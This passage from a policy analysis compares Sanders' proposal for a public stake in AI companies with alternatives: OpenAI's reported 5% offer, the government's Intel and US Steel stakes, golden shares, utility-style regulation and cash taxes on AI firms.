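The finding overstates Anthropic's position by treating an option for an economic emergency as a proposal. However, the Anthropic quotation is about using a fund to "shape the sector's behavior", which is closer to what Sanders wants than anything in the OpenAI quotation.

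Musk doesn't belong on the list because his April post on X, quoted by The Center Square, called for "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal checks, not a fund. He didn't define "high" in that sentence, but if it meant $60,000 a year for every American adult, the checks would cost about $16 trillion a year. That is more than twice total federal spending, and Sanders' entire Fund would cover about five months of it.

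### Trump's partnership with the public

Altman visited Washington in the first week of June and met Sanders and leaders of both parties. He and Sanders agreed on the principle of public shares but not on the amount. Munis reported that Sanders called their meeting a "good discussion" and described Altman as a "good politician".

On Friday 5 June, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that a public share in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". He spoke of giving people "pieces" of the companies and expected them to like AI better if they profited from it. People in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

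Trump's cabinet had not agreed on where the shares should go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, Semafor reported in mid-June. A fund could pay adults who had lost their jobs to AI, but money in a Trump Account belongs to a child, who generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. The accounts can hold only funds that track an index of mostly American companies, so Bessent would have to sell the AI shares first or ask Congress to change the rules.

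Lutnick's version involved a national wealth fund. Trump ordered a plan for one in February 2025, but officials abandoned it later that year because of concerns about the national debt.

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's 5% at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. That is a one-time amount of about $125 per American. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Even if all the companies in Sanders' estimate gave 5%, the yearly payment would be about $100.

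Few people outside OpenAI were very enthusiastic. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were cool to the idea, and the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she was skeptical. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, called it a "head-scratcher". Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt.

Trump said in June 2026 that he would soon bring together 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". The Congressional Research Service wrote in August that the White House had released no details of these plans as of July. As of early December, there is no public sign of an agreement.

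Even a gift of shares would probably need an act of Congress. According to American Action Forum's *AI*, lawmakers would have to set up the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide when it could sell them and how to use the proceeds. Sanders' bill does most of this, so an administration that wanted a smaller voluntary fund could borrow parts of it.

### What the government got from Intel and US Steel

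The stakes Trump has already taken are the best guide to what a negotiated deal with an AI company might contain. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, for $20.47 each, when they were trading at nearly $25. It paid with $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and under a related Pentagon program.

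The government got no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). Intel delivered about two-thirds of the shares at once, and the rest are in escrow until it meets milestones in the Pentagon program. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the profits from it.

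By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, a gain of about $33 billion, or nearly $100 per American. Nobody has received any of that gain because the government hasn't sold the stake. Roytburg found that the gain doesn't appear in any budget document, since federal accounting treats share purchases as spending and has few ways to record a rise in their value.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain the government caused. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that chip stocks rose in general. But in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby notes that Intel rose far more than the main index of chip companies. He cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had called technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel's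 chips. If those calls helped, part of the public's profit came from the government promoting a company it partly owned over its rivals.

Mallaby also says that Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal, although it had announced cuts of that size before the government became a shareholder. As a passive owner that had promised to vote with the board, the government could do little about them. Sanders wants the Fund's directors to have a say in such decisions.

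US Steel is nearly the reverse, because the government has power over the company but no financial interest in it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the Trump administration demanded a golden share as a condition of approval. The share gives the government a veto over moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and closing certain plants. While Trump is in office, he or someone he chooses exercises the veto.

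Within three months, the government got US Steel to drop a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it. That single share did more for the workers than the government's 10% stake in Intel, although the plant's owner has to pay for keeping an uneconomic plant open.

Roytburg counts 30 such deals, in which at least four federal agencies have invested about $26.7 billion. No official list covers them all, and only one of the agencies has clear legal authority to own shares. The 2008 law that funded the bank rescues created a special inspector general to oversee that program, but today's stakes have no equivalent oversight. A lawsuit over the Intel stake argues that the government needs authorization from Congress to own part of a listed company. A House bill to renew the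 Defense Production Act would provide that authorization, including for stakes the government already holds.

### Voluntary gifts or a compulsory tax

| Plan or deal | Could the company refuse? | Size of stake | Government's power | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders' bill | No | 50% | Full votes and board seats | Americans, through payments and services |
| OpenAI's reported offer | Yes | 5% | Not specified | Citizens, through a fund like Alaska's |
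| Lutnick's preference | Apparently | Undecided | Undecided | A sovereign wealth fund |
| Bessent's preference | Apparently | Undecided | Undecided | Children with Trump Accounts |
| Intel | Formally yes | About 10% | Votes mostly promised to the board | The government |
| US Steel | Only by giving up the merger | One golden share | Veto over listed decisions | Nobody |

Bearer-Friend and Polcz see little good in the voluntary plans. They call a contract between the government and a single company "another form of corruption, with AI companies bribing Trump to stall regulation". They argue that nobody gives away billions of dollars for nothing, so the public would give up something in return and might never learn what. They expect such deals to produce non-voting shares or a right to some revenue, which this administration or the next could cancel without asking the public.

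The timing of OpenAI's offer gives them some support, because the offer became public while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Mallaby suspects another motive, that Altman wanted to show investors before OpenAI's stock market listing that the government supported him and would send the company business. Neither point proves that anyone made a trade. Roytburg, writing about the Intel stake, reports that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, which raises a different worry. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that a trust managed by Trump's children holds his assets.

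A large gift would also be awkward for a company's directors. Delaware law allows companies to make reasonable gifts to the public, but $42.6 billion might not count as reasonable. If shareholders sued, the directors would naturally argue that the gift had won the company goodwill in Washington, which is roughly what Bearer-Friend and Polcz accuse them of.

One argument for voluntary stakes is that a company that agrees to hand over shares has little ground to call it a taking, so the public could own the shares without waiting years for a Supreme Court ruling. A 5% stake would also reduce existing owners' holdings by about a twentieth instead of half, so it would discourage investment much less. Google would not have to separate its AI from its search engine within 90 days. Someone who thinks Sanders' bill will never pass could reasonably prefer a voluntary 5% stake.

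That case depends on companies being free to refuse. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June and lifted them on 1 July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Semafor suggested such controls could become a step towards public stakes if Trump chose to use pressure. A company whose next product depends on a president's approval may not feel able to refuse a request for shares. The Constitution offers some protection, since the Supreme Court held in *Koontz* that officials can't demand money or property for a land permit unless the demand relates to the project's effects. Nobody has tested whether that reasoning covers AI models, and a company that had just resolved a dispute with the White House would be unlikely to sue.

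If giving is voluntary, OpenAI could also give up 5% while Google gives nothing, leaving only OpenAI's shareholders to bear the cost. This may be why Altman wants all the leading developers to contribute the same share, but Microsoft and Meta have no obvious reason to agree.

Companies could also sell shares to the government, as Intel in effect did. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that AI companies' high valuations would make this expensive. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a tenth of the company would cost about $85 billion, nearly ten times what the government put into Intel. The Congressional Research Service describes a cheaper version in Britain, which set up a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups.

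The size of a stake and whether it is compulsory are separate questions, though the debate tends to assume that only a voluntary stake would be small. Congress could require every large AI developer to give 5% in non-voting shares. Because the law would be public and apply to all of them, it would answer most of Bearer-Friend and Polcz's worry about private bargains and solve Altman's problem with competitors who don't contribute. Companies could still challenge it as a taking, but if the government lost, it would owe a tenth as much as it would for a 50% stake. Non-voting shares couldn't provide the power over companies that Sanders considers more important than the checks.

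David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has objected to public stakes of any kind. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, he worries partly about what Democrats could do with them once back in power. Baker, on the left, has a similar worry about Trump's power. Both concerns are reasonable, because whoever designs a public stake will not control it for long.

### A golden share or public-utility regulation

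Avi-Yonah thinks the main reason for the government to own part of an AI company is to regulate it. He doubts that ordinary shares are a good source of revenue and would prefer the government to hold a golden share in each leading developer. He argues that AI poses at least as great a national security risk as quantum computing, a field where the government announced $2 billion of stakes in nine companies in May 2026.

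A golden share could do more for safety than holding half of the votes. Sanders' Commission could influence a release only through its directors, who might have to win over a divided board. A golden share could require the government's consent before a company releases a new model. It would also leave the private owners' claim on profits intact, which should make it less damaging to investment and easier to defend in court.

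But the government can apparently stop a release without owning anything. It did so with Anthropic's models in June, using export controls. Congress could also require approval for the most powerful models by law, with published standards and a right of appeal. US Steel's golden share has neither, and it leaves the decision to one politician. A golden share is faster to arrange than a licensing law, though, because a president can negotiate with each company without waiting for Congress.

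Avi-Yonah also suggests going further by treating AI companies as public utilities. American states and the federal government developed such regulation in the late 19th and early 20th centuries for railways, electricity, water and telephones. A regulator typically made the company serve every customer on fair terms and set prices that covered its costs plus a reasonable profit. Avi-Yonah quotes the historian William Novak, who shows that lawmakers extended the idea to warehouses, hotels, ice plants and milk.

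Of Avi-Yonah's proposals, price control fits AI worst at the moment. It protects customers who have only one supplier, but AI developers are competing hard enough to cut their prices. It would make more sense if the industry shrank to one or two companies, which Avi-Yonah considers possible. His case for continuous official supervision is stronger, because it rests on the damage that very capable AI could do, not on its price. Drug approval or nuclear reactor licensing might be a closer model for that supervision than the regulation of electricity companies.

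Neither of his alternatives would give anyone a check. Utility regulation might share some of the gains through lower prices, but mostly with people who use AI a lot. Avi-Yonah warns that under public ownership, voters may blame the government for failing to prevent harm. This risk would be greater with a golden share, because officials with a veto would have personally approved the product.

### Taxing the companies in cash

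The simplest alternative is to tax AI companies in cash and spend the revenue on the same things. Axios quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, as saying "JUST. TAX. THEM." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a basic income.

Congress could raise the tax on profits. An extra 10% on the $492 billion that Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earned in fiscal years ending between June 2025 and January 2026 would raise about $49 billion, or $144 for each American, if the companies didn't find ways to report lower profits. That is much less than Sanders' $1,000 but more than the roughly $60 that half of those companies' recent dividends would provide. The tax would apply to each company's whole business, so the government wouldn't have to decide which parts of Google count as AI. But it would collect nothing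 from a developer that was still losing money.

A tax on use would reach those developers. Some people have proposed taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. Developers usually charge by the token. A 10% tax on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would have raised about $1.3 billion, or roughly $4 a person, though its sales have grown a lot since. Customers would probably pay much of the tax through higher prices. A fixed charge per token would raise the prices of cheap models by the largest percentage, so a tax set as a percentage of the price would be fairer.

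Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that a robot that takes over a worker's job should be taxed as the worker was. This would link the tax to the job losses Sanders fears, and Gates saw slowing automation down as a possible benefit. But a tax office would have to decide which machine or software had replaced which worker. That may be possible when a factory installs a robot arm, but is much harder when an accounting firm gives its staff a chatbot and hires fewer graduates the next year.

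Cash taxes would give the government no shareholder votes, which Sanders would see as a defect and almost all of his critics as an advantage. A tax on profits would also avoid the bill's main constitutional problems, since the Sixteenth Amendment clearly allows it. Congress could start with a low rate and raise it if AI began to displace workers in large numbers. Sanders' plan would be much harder to phase in this way, because private investors would lose half of their shares before anyone knew whether the forecast of mass unemployment was right.
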